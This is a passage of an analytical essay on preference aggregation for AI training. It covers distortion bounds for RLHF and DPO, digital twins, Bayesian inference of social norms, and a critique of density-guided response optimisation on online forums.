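In the example with replies A and B, everyone always picks the reply they value more. Real annotators are less consistent, and how often they pick each reply can show how strongly they prefer it. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model, the 60% who value A slightly more pick it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who strongly favour B almost never pick A. A then wins about 44% of comparisons, so the pooled model ranks B first, as the average values do. But if annotators were more consistent, so that the majority picked A more than five times in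 six, the model would rank A first again.

Gölz and colleagues asked how badly a method can do under this kind of wavering. They define its *distortion* as the best average utility any model could have given users, divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people pick what they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

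If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At β = 5 this is about 2.5. Suppose that one person in 100 values one reply at 1 and every other reply at 0. The other 99 people value that reply at 0 and each of the other replies at about 0.004. The one person's near-certain choices exactly offset the slight preferences of the 99, so every pair of replies splits 50:50. The first reply has an average utility of 0.01, about 2.5 times that of any other, but the developer can't tell from the comparisons which reply it is.

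*Nash learning*, a method that looks for a mix of replies that would win at least half its comparisons against any other mix, achieves this lower limit. Standard RLHF does not achieve it. If nothing keeps the trained model close to the original, RLHF's distortion is roughly β or more when β is large, and at most the square of that limit (6.4 at β = 5). When developers restrict how far the model can move, as they do in practice, the worst case grows exponentially with β, and it is unbounded if the two replies in each pair aren't drawn independently. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

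Gölz and colleagues derive their bounds from worst-case populations, so the bounds don't show how much utility users of a real chatbot lose. Their model also treats hesitation as a sign of weak preference, so it would give less weight to an annotator who hesitates over a choice that matters greatly to her than to one who decides quickly and hardly cares. Still, their lower bound is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that enough comparisons will reveal what is best on average.

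### Learning from people who disagree

A pooled ranking can depend on which replies the developer happens to compare, just as the order of soup and curry depended on the sandwich. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of American opinion. For 306 of them, changing how often each option came up would change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it would change the winner. Pew hadn't asked anyone to compare options in pairs, so they estimated the strength of each group's preferences from its survey answers. The figures therefore show what pooled training could do with such opinions, but they don't measure its effect on any deployed model.

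Shirali and colleagues then asked what a developer would need in order to recover the average utility of people whose preferences differ. Even an unlimited number of anonymous comparisons isn't enough, but two labels from the same annotator help. Suppose annotators split 50:50 over a pair of replies. If everyone is indifferent, a person who judges the pair twice, without remembering her first answer, will agree with herself half the time. If half the annotators strongly favour each reply, nearly everyone will give the same answer twice. The repeated labels show how much of the split comes from stable disagreement, and Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. The correction is only approximate, but all it requires knowing about the annotators is that the same person gave both labels.

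A developer can in principle recover the average exactly if every type of person labels every pair and all of them follow the Bradley–Terry model. The method uses only the pairs on which the types agree. For one person whose utilities differ by *d*, the odds of picking the first reply are *e^d*. The odds that a whole panel picks it, given that the panel is unanimous, are the product of the members' odds:

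$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all pick A})}{\Pr(\text{all pick B})} = e^{d_1} \times e^{d_2} \times \dots \times e^{d_k} = e^{d_1+d_2+\dots+d_k}$$

A panel of five might have three members from the 60% who value A at 1 and two from the 40% who value B at 10. Their values for A minus their values for B add up to 3 − 20 = −17. Dividing by five gives −3.4, which is the difference between the average values of 0.6 for A and 4 for B.

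But such a panel would rarely be unanimous. It would agree on B about 2% of the time and on A less than once in a billion, so a developer would discard nearly all of the labels and learn little more than that B is ahead. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable with more than three types if the developer wants the exact average and trains the language model directly on the labels. The developer could instead fit a separate reward model to each type and average them, which uses all the labels but takes more computation and storage.

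An experiment tested the unanimity method on a language model, Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types of people who liked long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for the directly trained model. The gain is modest, and developers working with real data don't have a list of types.

Shirali and colleagues also warn against using trained models to represent a population's collective preferences, even when the averaging is done correctly. They see such a model as a tool for making decisions. The warning applies even more to models trained on anonymous labels. A forum's upvotes also pool anonymous judgements, but a developer who trains on them, as Gerard and Volkova did, can heed the warning by claiming only to predict what the forum accepts.

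### Digital twins

Some researchers try to model particular people instead. A *digital twin* is a language model that is given detailed information about someone and asked to answer questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing news, and compared 1,784 participants with their twins on 164 outcomes.

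For each outcome they computed the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. It averaged about 0.20. If answers are roughly bell-shaped, twins with that correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, when a coin toss would manage 50%. Peng and colleagues also measured how close each twin came to its person's exact answer, where 1 is a perfect match:

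| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the language model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Everything, including 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra answers made the twins slightly better at telling people apart but no more accurate than using demographic facts alone. The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, staying too close to the middle, as a pooled score does. Peng and colleagues tried several other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation was 0.23.

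The twins predicted group averages better than individual answers, but still not well. Their average answer missed the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, and a researcher could get roughly the same error by asking ten people. Someone who guessed the true average for everybody would typically be wrong about each person by a full standard deviation, and predictions that correlated at 0.20 with people's answers could reduce that error by only about 2%. Any forecaster does better on groups because individual quirks largely cancel out in an average, so the twins' better results there aren't evidence that the model has learned what the group is like.

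More recent results are better. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. The best of the 60 methods they tried reached a correlation of 0.59 and an accuracy of 78.8%. Their 183 test questions came from the same survey as the information about each person, so the answers were probably easier to predict than behaviour in a new experiment. Correlations in this field also aren't always comparable. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier team got a much higher figure by correlating each person's answers across questions. A twin can score well on that measure just by giving the most common answer to each question.

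### Data about particular people

To learn one annotator's utilities, a developer could ask her the same questions many times. If she follows the Bradley–Terry model and picks A over B 73% of the time, her utility for A is about 1 higher than for B. This method is impractical for strong preferences, because someone who values B more by 10 would pick A only about once in 22,000 comparisons. The developer would instead have to ask her to compare a series of intermediate replies, each only slightly better than the last. The annotator may also remember her earlier answers and repeat them, in which case asking again adds no information.

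Knowing who gave each label lets the developer group each person's answers, but this helps only if that person labelled enough pairs. If a thousand annotators each made one comparison, the developer would learn no more about individuals by knowing their names. If each made 50, the developer could start to see who consistently prefers short replies, and could fit a separate score for each person and check it against comparisons left out of the fitting.

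He could also ask people how much they value each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an ordinary least-squares fit to people's utilities recovers the average for every option, whatever the hidden differences. In the example with A and B, honest ratings from 0 to 10 would give averages of 0.6 and 4. But this only works if people use the scale in the same way, and they have a reason to exaggerate. If the majority noticed that B was winning and rated A at 10, A's average would rise to 6 and it would win, although nobody's preferences had changed.

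## How can a shared norm be told apart from individual desires?

Pooling evidence from many people makes more sense for inferring a norm than for inferring a utility function, because each person has their own desires. If everyone in the cafeteria shares a norm, as Tan and Ong assume, each diner the stranger watches gives her more evidence about it.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly this evidence can build up. Suppose the stranger thinks at first that a norm of returning trays is as likely as not. She also assumes that a diner returns her tray with probability 0.8 if the norm exists and 0.4 if it doesn't. Write *N* for the norm and *C* for a returned tray. After she has seen one diner return a tray, the probability of the norm is

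$$P(N \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid N)\,P(N)}{P(C \mid N)\,P(N) + P(C \mid \text{no } N)\,P(\text{no } N)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

The odds that the norm exists start at 1 to 1. Each returned tray doubles them, because 80% of diners return their trays under the norm and 40% do so without it. After three returned trays the odds are 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. Each tray left behind divides the odds by three, because 20% of diners leave their trays under the norm and 60% do so without it.

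Doubling the odds for each diner assumes that the diners decide independently, once we know whether there is a norm. Friends who copy one another still count as a single decision, and independence also fails if something other than a norm affects everyone. Suppose that 40% of cafeterias without a norm charge a deposit on trays, which makes every diner return hers, and that nobody returns a tray in the other 60%. A diner in a cafeteria without a norm still returns her tray with probability 0.4, but the probability that three diners in a row all return theirs is now also 0.4. Seeing all three do so would raise the probability of a norm only to 0.56.

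The figure of 0.4 matters even more. In the tidy cafeteria, 80 of the 100 diners like returning their trays and nobody feels any pressure to. If the stranger visits and sees 80 returned trays and 20 abandoned ones, her assumptions put the odds of a norm at more than 300 trillion to one. She would be practically certain of a norm that doesn't exist, and further lunches would make her more certain. If she had known that 80% of these diners would return their trays anyway, she would have learned nothing from the count. She needs to know roughly how many diners would return a tray if there were no norm, but not what each of them wants.

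### What a scolding adds

Scolding is usually stronger evidence of a norm than compliance, because people have many reasons to clear up after themselves but fewer to confront someone they don't know who hasn't. Suppose somebody objects to a diner leaving her tray 30% of the time if there is a norm and 2% of the time if there isn't. One scolding then multiplies the odds of a norm by 15, almost as much as four returned trays. If an observer starts at even odds, seeing a diner leave her tray lowers the probability of a norm to 0.25, and seeing her scolded for it raises the probability to 0.83.

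She learns much less from silence. Even where there is a norm, 70% of abandoned trays draw no comment, so one uncriticised tray lowers the odds that there is a norm by only about 30%.

This depends on scoldings being rare where there is no norm. Nathan Lloyd and Peter Lewis, in a paper in *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), point out that people also punish one another by mistake, late, or out of revenge. If bad-tempered regulars scold strangers 15% of the time without a norm and 30% of the time with one, a scolding only doubles the odds that the norm exists, as a single returned tray does. What the scolder says can help, since "people here clear their own tables" is harder to explain as a private grudge.

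### How people make the inference

Stephen Cranefield and colleagues had already used Bayesian tests to calculate how likely a candidate norm was, according to the survey in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026). Tan and Ong asked whether ordinary people reason similarly. They recruited 200 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them two stories, each with an "actor" who could follow a possible norm and a "judge" who could enforce it. In the first, Bailey leaves a tray in a restaurant while Casey watches, and Casey can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the second, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

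Tan and Ong compared three models of how people think norms and desires lead to action:

- In the *fully connected* model, a norm affects what people want, and both the norm and their desires affect what they do.
- In the *joint effect* model, norms and desires both affect actions, but a norm doesn't change anyone's desires.
- In the *desire mediation* model, a norm affects actions only by changing what people want.

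They also tested two reduced models, one with desires only and one with norms only. For each story, they randomly assigned participants to one of five sets of questions. Four sets asked, for example, how likely Casey was to want the tray returned, or how likely Bailey was to return it if there was a norm but Bailey didn't want to. Tan and Ong used these answers to set the probabilities in each model. They then compared the models' conclusions with the answers to the fifth set, in which participants saw what the characters did and judged how likely the norm and the desires were. The correlations were:

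| Model | Tray story | Littering story |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Participants combined evidence from different characters. They thought a norm less likely when the actor broke it, and more likely again when the judge objected. Their other answers also favoured the fully connected model. They thought a norm would change what the characters wanted, which the joint effect model rules out. They also thought it would change what a character did even if the character's desires stayed the same, which the desire mediation model rules out.

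But the correlations don't clearly favour the same model. In the tray story, the fully connected model came behind both rivals and did no better than the model without norms. Tan and Ong suggest that participants may have had different theories in mind, which averaging would hide. The fully connected model did best in the littering story, perhaps because people often want to do what a prohibition forbids, so wanting and obeying are easier to tell apart. Its average correlation across the two stories was 0.939, against 0.931 for the joint effect model. This is good evidence that people consider both norms and desires, but weak evidence about how they think the two are connected.

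The experiment also leaves out how a stranger gets from seeing what most people do to a belief about what others expect. Tan and Ong call this a separate question, and they deliberately set aside descriptive norms because an observer can learn what most people do by watching. Many participants were already sure that the norms existed before anyone in the stories acted, which made it hard to measure how much compliance would have persuaded them. Tan and Ong didn't test whether a scolding persuades people more than compliance does. Because the restaurant was fictional, nobody could check whether participants' conclusions about its customs were right.

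### Teaching machines the rules

In a computer simulation, the correct answer is known. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, placed a newcomer among three experienced agents in a simulated world of apple orchards and a river that gradually fills with dirt. The simulation is a *Markov game*, in which several agents act step by step and each step depends on the current state of the world. The experienced agents followed five rules, such as "don't take apples from someone else's territory" and "if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it". The newcomer had to identify these five among 68 possible rules by watching the others.

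For each candidate rule *ν*, the newcomer updates its probability whenever it sees an agent take an action *a*:

$$P_{t+1}(\nu) \propto \pi(a \mid \nu)\,P_t(\nu), \qquad \pi(a \mid \nu) \propto e^{Q^{\nu}(a)}$$

Here *Q^ν(a)* is how good the action would look to an agent who obeys the rule but otherwise pursues its own interests, and *π* converts this into the probability that the agent chooses it. Suppose an agent walks past a neighbour's apples. If there is no rule and taking them is better than walking past by 2, the agent would walk past only 12% of the time. If a rule makes taking them worse by 2, the agent would walk past 88% of the time. Seeing this once therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about seven. Walking past a bare tree is almost no evidence of a rule, because the agent had no reason to stop.

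The newcomer can calculate this because it knows the others want apples, whereas the stranger in the cafeteria can only guess how much diners mind a walk.

The newcomer learned most of the five rules within 300 steps, while earlier trial-and-error methods had needed millions. But it also learned many rules nobody was following. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. When the experienced agents followed just one rule, only 6% of the rules the newcomer accepted were real.

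Some of these mistakes were near-duplicates. The newcomer judged each rule separately, so accepting a rule about a river more than 40% dirty didn't make it doubt an overlapping rule about a river more than 30% dirty. Other mistakes are more worrying for an observer of real communities. For example, the newcomer concluded that agents mustn't move when the river was more than 55% dirty. No such rule existed, but the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions because the cleaners kept the river cleaner than that.

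The newcomer also missed a real rule because it was difficult to obey. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners and often failed to catch them. After 300 steps, the newcomer assigned a probability of only 40% to the rule's existence. A person might have seen a farmer running after a cleaner with apples and realised that he was trying to pay.

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan started with three agents and no established rules. Each agent assumed that the others might share some norms, tried following rules it thought they might hold, and took their behaviour as evidence of which rules were shared. The agents came to agree on a set of rules, many of which served no purpose. Unlike someone who only watches, a newcomer who acts on a mistaken belief about a norm gives everyone else evidence that the norm exists.

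### Different goals, the same limits

Engineers have a related problem when they want a robot to learn what it mustn't do. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or clearing the table. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes an early method for cases where we already know what the demonstrator wants to minimise, such as the length of her route. The method searches for routes she could have taken that would have achieved this aim better. If she was trying to achieve it, those routes must have broken some rule.

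Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, explain that a learner shown only one task may forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do, even though most of it was just not useful to her. They therefore used demonstrators with different goals and looked for one set of limits that fitted them all. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with walls it could pass through at a penalty. From one task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning from each task separately and combining the ten results didn't work either. When the learner used all ten tasks together, it recovered roughly the right maze.

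This is the same idea as pooling diners. If a man in a hurry and a woman with an hour to spare both cross the room to the rack, convenience probably isn't the reason. But a constraint shows up in behaviour only when it stops somebody from doing what they want. Kim and colleagues prove that, to recover the constraint exactly, a learner may need as many different demonstrators as there are combinations of situation and action, and the constraint must hold each one back. In a room of 25 squares with five possible moves from each, that is 125 demonstrators. They think exact recovery is the wrong goal for most purposes, since a robot can act safely without learning the constraint in places it will never go.

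Kim and colleagues gave the learner each demonstrator's goal. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to infer goals and limits together. They simulated people crossing a small grid. Some preferred grass and some preferred rocks, but water was off limits to all of them. The learner received 20 unlabelled routes. It sorted them into two groups, estimated each group's preferences, and marked a square as forbidden if doing so made the observed routes more likely. It then repeated these steps with the improved estimates.

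The learner found the water, but it also marked as forbidden several ordinary squares that nobody had crossed. Shah and colleagues then tested how much it helped to allow for two kinds of taste. Across 50 runs, doing so raised a score combining how many forbidden squares the learner found with how many of its guesses were right only from 0.891 to 0.907, a small gain compared with the variation between runs. In this simple setting, the learner could find the shared limits about as well when it treated everyone as having the same tastes.

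The experiment doesn't show that the method can tell a rule from a shared dislike, though, because both groups also disliked water. People who all hate getting wet will go round a pond whether or not there is a sign telling them to. Norms also differ from the limits in Shah and colleagues' method because people sometimes break norms. The method handles only absolute limits, so a single diner who left her tray would rule out a norm of returning trays.

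### Language models as newcomers

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human customs, so a fair test of whether they can infer a norm has to use one they couldn't already know. For *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 arbitrary norms for simulated cafés, shops and other places, such as queuing in a zigzag or using only certain doors. The model joins an established community for 200 steps and has its own task to complete. It can see what everybody does, and a red cross appears on anyone who breaks the norm. Li and colleagues then test whether it can complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

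Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 90.7%, so it had mostly struggled to work out what the norm was. They also took the best human result for each norm, and these averaged 88%, so an average person would probably do worse.

The models learned most from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents mustn't move near members of another group. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 such moves without penalty, and dropped it only after being penalised itself. Every violation in this world draws a penalty, so the first of those moves should have been enough to reject the belief.

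GPT-5.6 Sol was better at ignoring habits that weren't norms. Li and colleagues took eight norms that it had mastered and had all the other agents also follow an unrelated habit, which no one was punished for skipping. The model never mistook this habit for the norm, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight. So it could tell a common practice from an enforced one, at least where enforcement was immediate, public and always correct. Violations in everyday settings, such as a cafeteria, aren't marked so clearly.

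### Where do desires come from?

All these methods assume that an observer can at least describe people's desires separately from the norms around them. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) rejects that assumption. It develops a theory that Leibo and co-authors first put forward in 2024. In this account, people mostly act by answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The paper models a person as a language model that has a store of memories and continues the pattern the situation suggests.

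In their example, Alice is hungry and sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she likes apples, she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden has much the same effect. Her taste, Bob's request and the prohibition are all sentences in memory that change what she is likely to do next. The prohibition differs mainly in that it applies more widely, since she will remember it whenever there are apples around.

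On this view, a norm is whatever a community's customary pattern of approval and disapproval encourages, and people's tastes also grow out of experience, culture and contact with others. Leibo and colleagues criticise theories of rational choice because the researcher must supply preferences from outside, and small changes in the numbers can produce quite different results. The stranger's 0.4 is open to this objection. It is supposed to be the chance that a diner would return her tray if there were no norm, but a diner may like a tidy table because people have praised her for clearing up since she was three. Even recognising disapproval takes local knowledge, because a community's customs also determine which gestures count as a rebuke.

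Leibo and colleagues say their theory is preferable to rational choice because it explains the same facts with fewer assumptions, but this is doubtful. Although they don't assume a list of tastes, they assume a network that has absorbed much of a culture, which is hardly simple. They also distinguish what people share from what they don't. In their account, adults from the same culture have nearly the same network and differ mainly in their memories. But this doesn't match the distinction between norms and desires, because the shared network can contain tastes and one person's memories can contain prohibitions.

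The objection is strongest against anyone who asks what people would desire if no society had ever influenced them. The stranger asks only what today's diners, with their current tastes, would do if nobody expected them to return their trays. That question can have an answer wherever their tastes came from. Tan and Ong's fully connected model already allows norms to shape desires, but it needs a figure for what people want when there is no norm. That figure may be hard to find if a norm has been in place for generations.

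Ordinary records of behaviour probably can't decide between the two theories as a whole, because Leibo and colleagues claim that theirs can reproduce anything that utility explains, including responses to incentives. More specific disagreements are easier to test, for example by watching the same people in different company. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that, when agents care about one another's rewards, an observer can't work out what each wants for itself without seeing them in several groups. If a diner returns her tray whether she is with colleagues, with family or alone, she is less likely to be responding to any one group's expectations, though she may have internalised a norm from elsewhere.

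An experiment could go further by randomly choosing half the branches of a cafeteria chain and having staff there thank diners who return their trays and ask the others to do so. Researchers would ask the diners privately, before the change and a year after it, how much they mind clearing up. They would also watch what the same diners do in a branch where nobody asks. If the diners still mind just as much and leave their trays in that branch, the norm has changed their behaviour without changing their desires, and an observer can treat the norm and the desires separately. If they have come to like clearing up and do it everywhere, the norm has partly shaped their desires, and an observer who arrives after that year can't use those desires to estimate what the diners would have done without the norm.

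Leibo and colleagues also predict that changing people's memories of what others do will change their behaviour, and that changing more of those memories will change it more. Researchers could test this by showing some diners footage of people leaving their trays on the table, then letting them eat alone. A diner who returns her tray because she likes a tidy table should keep returning it, while one who is following precedent should start to leave it. The researchers would have to make sure the footage didn't also suggest that the staff preferred to clear the tables themselves, because that would give even a diner with fixed desires a reason to change.

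## What does a language model learn when it is trained on what a community accepts?

Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer had 68 possible rules to choose from. Nobody has a list like that for a real online community, because members rarely write down what makes a good reply. Few communities could pay annotators to compare thousands of replies. Gerard and Volkova designed *density-guided response optimisation* (DGRO) to work without written rules or annotators' comparisons.

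### From old replies to training pairs

Suppose someone asks a baking forum why her bread is so dense, and a developer has two candidate replies. The method has five steps:

1. The developer runs every past question and reply through a sentence encoder, a program that turns each text into an *embedding*. This is a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. She does the same with the new question and the two candidates.
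2. She finds the 150 past conversations whose embeddings are nearest to the new question.
3. She collects the replies from those conversations and calculates how densely they cluster around each candidate.
4. She labels the candidate in the denser region "preferred" and the other "dispreferred".
5. After doing this for many questions, she trains a language model on the pairs with DPO, as if annotators had supplied the labels.

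For step 3, Gerard and Volkova use a *kernel*, a function that converts the distance between two embeddings into a closeness score. Write *x* for the candidate's embedding, *x_j* for the embedding of a past reply, and *B(h)* for the set of conversations most like the new question *h* in community *c*. The density is

$$p(x \mid h,c) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{|B(h)|}\sum_{j\in B(h)} K_\sigma(x,x_j), \qquad K_\sigma(x,x_j)=e^{-\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

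The closeness score is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as embeddings get further apart. The number σ sets how fast the score falls, and σ is calculated with a standard rule from the median distance between embeddings.

In an example with σ = 1 and only three past replies, the replies lie at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 from the first candidate, so their scores are 0.88, 0.61 and 0.14, which average 0.54. They lie at distances 2, 2.5 and 3 from the second candidate, so their average score is 0.06. The developer therefore labels the first candidate "preferred".

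The formula doesn't include votes. A past reply with 500 upvotes adds no more to the density than an equally close one with two.

### Do typical replies win more votes?

To check the ranking, Gerard and Volkova needed pairs of replies where they already knew which one a forum favoured. They used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Stanford describes as 385,000 "collective human preferences" over replies to questions and instructions on Reddit. *Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023) explains that researchers inferred these preferences from votes and timing, without asking users to compare the replies. If a reply posted at noon has 60 votes and one posted at nine that morning has 40, they take the forum to prefer the noon reply, because it got more votes despite having less time to be seen. If the noon reply had only 30 votes, they couldn't infer that the forum preferred the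 earlier one, which might be ahead only because it was posted first.

This rule removes the advantage of posting early, but other distortions remain. For example, people may vote for a reply because it is already ahead, and the two replies may have received their votes from different people.

Gerard and Volkova embedded the replies in one part of the dataset without using the votes, then checked the density ranking against the votes on separate pairs. They compared this local density with global density, which ignores context, and with a supervised reward model trained on the votes.

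| Forum | Global density | Local density | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources (r/askhr) | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| Baking (r/askbaking) | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| Cookery (r/askculinary) | 51% | 57% | 72% |
| History (r/askhistorians) | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| Debate (r/changemyview) | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| Social science (r/asksocialscience) | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| Science fiction (r/asksciencefiction) | 49% | 65% | 72% |

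Local density beat guessing in every forum without using any votes. Gerard and Volkova's claim that it approaches the supervised model holds in the history forum, where local density gained 22 points over a coin toss and the supervised model gained 24. In the cookery forum, however, it gained 7 points and the supervised model 22, so density missed most of what a model could learn from the votes there.

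The method also did better where the votes were more lopsided. Gerard and Volkova sorted the pairs by the ratio between the two replies' votes and found that this ratio had a correlation of 0.48 with accuracy across all the forums. The correlation reached 0.90 in the science fiction forum and 0.81 in the human resources forum. They report that five of the seven correlations were statistically significant, but their table shows only four as significant. The other three are 0.26, 0.45 and 0.60.

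They argue that this pattern rules out a fixed bias, such as a tendency to favour certain replies whatever the question, but I don't think it does. Suppose the density simply rose with a reply's length, and voters usually liked longer replies. Replies that won by a wide margin would then tend to be the longer ones, and accuracy would rise with the margin, as it did here.

Next, the researchers trained language models on pairs of replies labelled by density and tested whether the models gave a higher average probability per word to the reply with more votes. They say the models recovered a "substantial fraction" of the accuracy that DPO achieves with labels from the votes, but random guessing, which would be right half the time, would also recover a substantial fraction of it. The result held for several base models, whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point.

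### Typical, tolerated or liked

The meaning of a density score depends on which replies go into the pool. In the Reddit test, the pool contained both the higher-voted and the lower-voted reply from each training pair. A high density therefore meant that a reply was typical of what people write in similar conversations, whether or not anyone liked it, which is closest to a descriptive norm.

Members had evidently tolerated both replies in each pair, since both had stayed up long enough to collect votes, but voters approved of one more than the other. So Gerard and Volkova found that, among replies these forums tolerate, typical ones tend to win more approval than unusual ones. This finding is useful, and the opposite result was possible. On a forum for jokes, voters may be tired of the usual punchline and reward a new one. If so, a developer who applied DGRO there would train her model to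 tell the usual joke, and she wouldn't find out without votes to check against.

Gerard and Volkova call their method descriptive, and their disclaimer about individual utilities is fair, because the method makes no use of who wrote or voted for what. But they also need a bridge from density to preference, and they state it as an assumption:

$$\arg\max_r \, p(r \mid c) \;\propto\; \arg\max_r \, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{preference}(r \mid c)\big]$$

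The left side is the reply *r* with the highest density in community *c*, and the right side is the reply with the highest expected preference. The symbol between them normally means "proportional to", which makes little sense for two replies, so the natural reading is that they are the same reply. The accompanying text makes a weaker claim, that accepted replies are "more likely" to be preferred ones.

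Whether the assumption is descriptive depends on what "expected preference" averages. If it averages the votes a reply would get, the assumption is a prediction about behaviour, and the Reddit test supports the weaker version of it, at least for those seven forums. If it averages what members privately prefer, the assumption brings back the individual preferences Gerard and Volkova set aside, along with the difficulty of adding up one person's strong preference and another's weak one. Their test can't support this second reading, because it compares what people write with how they vote, and both are group behaviour.

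They sometimes write as though they had tested more than this. They describe the votes as human judgements, and once say that annotators judged the favoured replies better, although the dataset's labels came from votes. They also compare their assumption to revealed preference theory. But that theory starts from a person's choice between available options, and a member who tells the baker to let her dough rise longer hasn't turned down the other replies in the forum.

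DGRO can make a model give a community's most common advice more often than the community does. Suppose 60% of the forum's replies to questions about dense bread recommend a longer rise and 40% recommend more water, and that these form two tight clusters far apart. A model that imitated the forum would suggest a longer rise 60% of the time. But the density is about 0.6 at the first cluster and 0.4 at the second, so DGRO trains the model on pairs in which the longer rise is always the right answer. This pushes the figure well above 60%, even though members accept both kinds of advice. The size of the increase depends on how strongly the training penalises departures from the original model.

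### Communities without labels

Gerard and Volkova intended DGRO for communities where nobody has labelled any replies. They tried it on eating disorder support groups on Twitter (about 43,000 posts), Reddit (9.2 million) and specialised forums (1.6 million), and on communities on the Russian social network VKontakte that document an armed conflict (8.3 million). Clinicians helped to collect the eating disorder data. Asking people in the eating disorder groups to compare replies could distress them, which is a good reason to look for a method that doesn't require it.

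They compared DGRO with the original model, with a model that saw examples from the community in its prompt, and with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate the community's text. The judges were three small commercial language models. Each judged every comparison three times, on relevance and on "authenticity", meaning how well a reply matched the community's usual tone and way of talking. DGRO won the following shares of comparisons:

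| Community | Against the original model | Against examples in the prompt | Against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict, VKontakte | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The fine-tuning column matters most, because fine-tuning uses the same text. The gains over fine-tuning are small, and one figure is in doubt. For the eating disorder groups on Reddit, Gerard and Volkova report a win rate of 58.8% (p < 0.001) in the body of their paper but 53.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points, in their table. The p-value would fit the higher figure but not the lower one. If the table is right, the true win rate could be barely above half.

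To check the language models' judgements, human experts assessed 200 examples, with three experts for each community. The models agreed with the majority of experts 78% of the time, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another. Random mistakes by the models would have made DGRO's advantage look smaller, because they pull any win rate towards 50%. But if the models shared a bias towards a certain style of writing, they could have created an advantage that community members wouldn't recognise.

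The experts and the models judged whether a reply suited the conversation and sounded as if it belonged, not whether members would upvote it, answer it or leave it up. In one of Gerard and Volkova's examples, a member is struggling with an urge to binge. The fine-tuned model says several times that it is sorry, while the DGRO model praises her progress and suggests that she pause and breathe. The second reply sounds more like a supportive member. But the group could still reject a reply that sounds like a member's, for example because it gives bad medical advice.

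These trials all used Pythia-2.8B, a small model by current standards. Small models tend to make poor use of examples in a prompt, so DGRO's lead over prompting might shrink with a stronger model. Gerard and Volkova varied the base model in the Reddit test but not in these trials.

They also report that the method fails when neither candidate resembles anything in the community, because it still has to rank one above the other. In a discussion of whether compounding pharmacies can safely supply semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, a real member had warned that nobody knew where the ingredients came from. The two machine-written candidates were a muddled question from a supposed pharmacist and a definition of the keto diet. The keto definition had the higher density, and the pair would have gone into the training data with nothing to distinguish it from the others.

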